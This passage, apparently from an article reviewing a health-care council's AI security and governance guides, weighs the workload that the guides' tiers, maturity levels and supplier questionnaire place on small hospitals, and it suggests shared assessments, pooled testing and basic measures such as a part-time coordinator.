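The council's tiers also work less well for small hospitals than they first appear to. The council suggests that a small hospital form a separate committee only after passing a threshold the hospital sets itself. But its example threshold is five AI systems, or one at the High or Critical level, so the X-ray tool alone would pass it. The council also says a hospital should reach the fourth of five "maturity" levels before using a high-risk system such as a diagnostic tool. At that level, the hospital audits its AI oversight regularly and updates its list of applicable rules every quarter. The council makes no exception for small hospitals.

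The questionnaire has the same problem. The April guide contains 101 questions, seven for the department that wants the tool and 94 for assessing the supplier. The council tells small hospitals to concentrate on the essential questions but doesn't mark which ones are essential. The June guide has a tiered questionnaire, which should help with simple products, but the council wants the full questionnaire for a High system. If asking each question, reading the answer and following up takes 15 minutes, one product takes about 25 hours, and ten would take a single employee more than six weeks.

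Hospitals could reduce this work by sharing it. Suppose five small hospitals want the same X-ray tool. If each completes the questionnaire alone, they spend 125 hours in total. If one completes it for all five and each then spends five hours on its own network and settings, they spend 50 hours. They could also pool results from testing the tool on their old X-rays, which would make it easier to detect a drop in accuracy after an update. A larger hospital, a regional network or a paid service could do the shared work. Each hospital would still have to decide who can switch the tool off and what the radiologists do after that.

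The council also lets hospitals with few resources rely on independent test reports from the supplier, as long as they test their own connections to the product. This division is sensible because every customer may use the same model, but each hospital connects it differently. The supplier chooses and pays the tester, though, so the hospital should check which attacks the test covered and whether the supplier fixed the problems it found.

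The guides do not include figures on how many hospitals follow such a process, what it costs or whether it prevents harm. Employees of hospitals and device makers helped write them, and Ed Gaudet, one of the leaders of both projects, is from Censinet, which sells software for vetting health-care suppliers. That is a reason to ask which tasks a small hospital needs, but the guides are free and hospitals can follow them without buying anything.

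The objection is a good argument against a small hospital having a separate AI security unit or the full set of committees and audits, but a weaker one against a few basic measures. The 150-bed hospital could name a part-time coordinator, share the supplier assessment, insist on notice of updates and practise working without the tool. If it can't spare anyone to check the updates, it should decide in phase 0 not to buy the tool.
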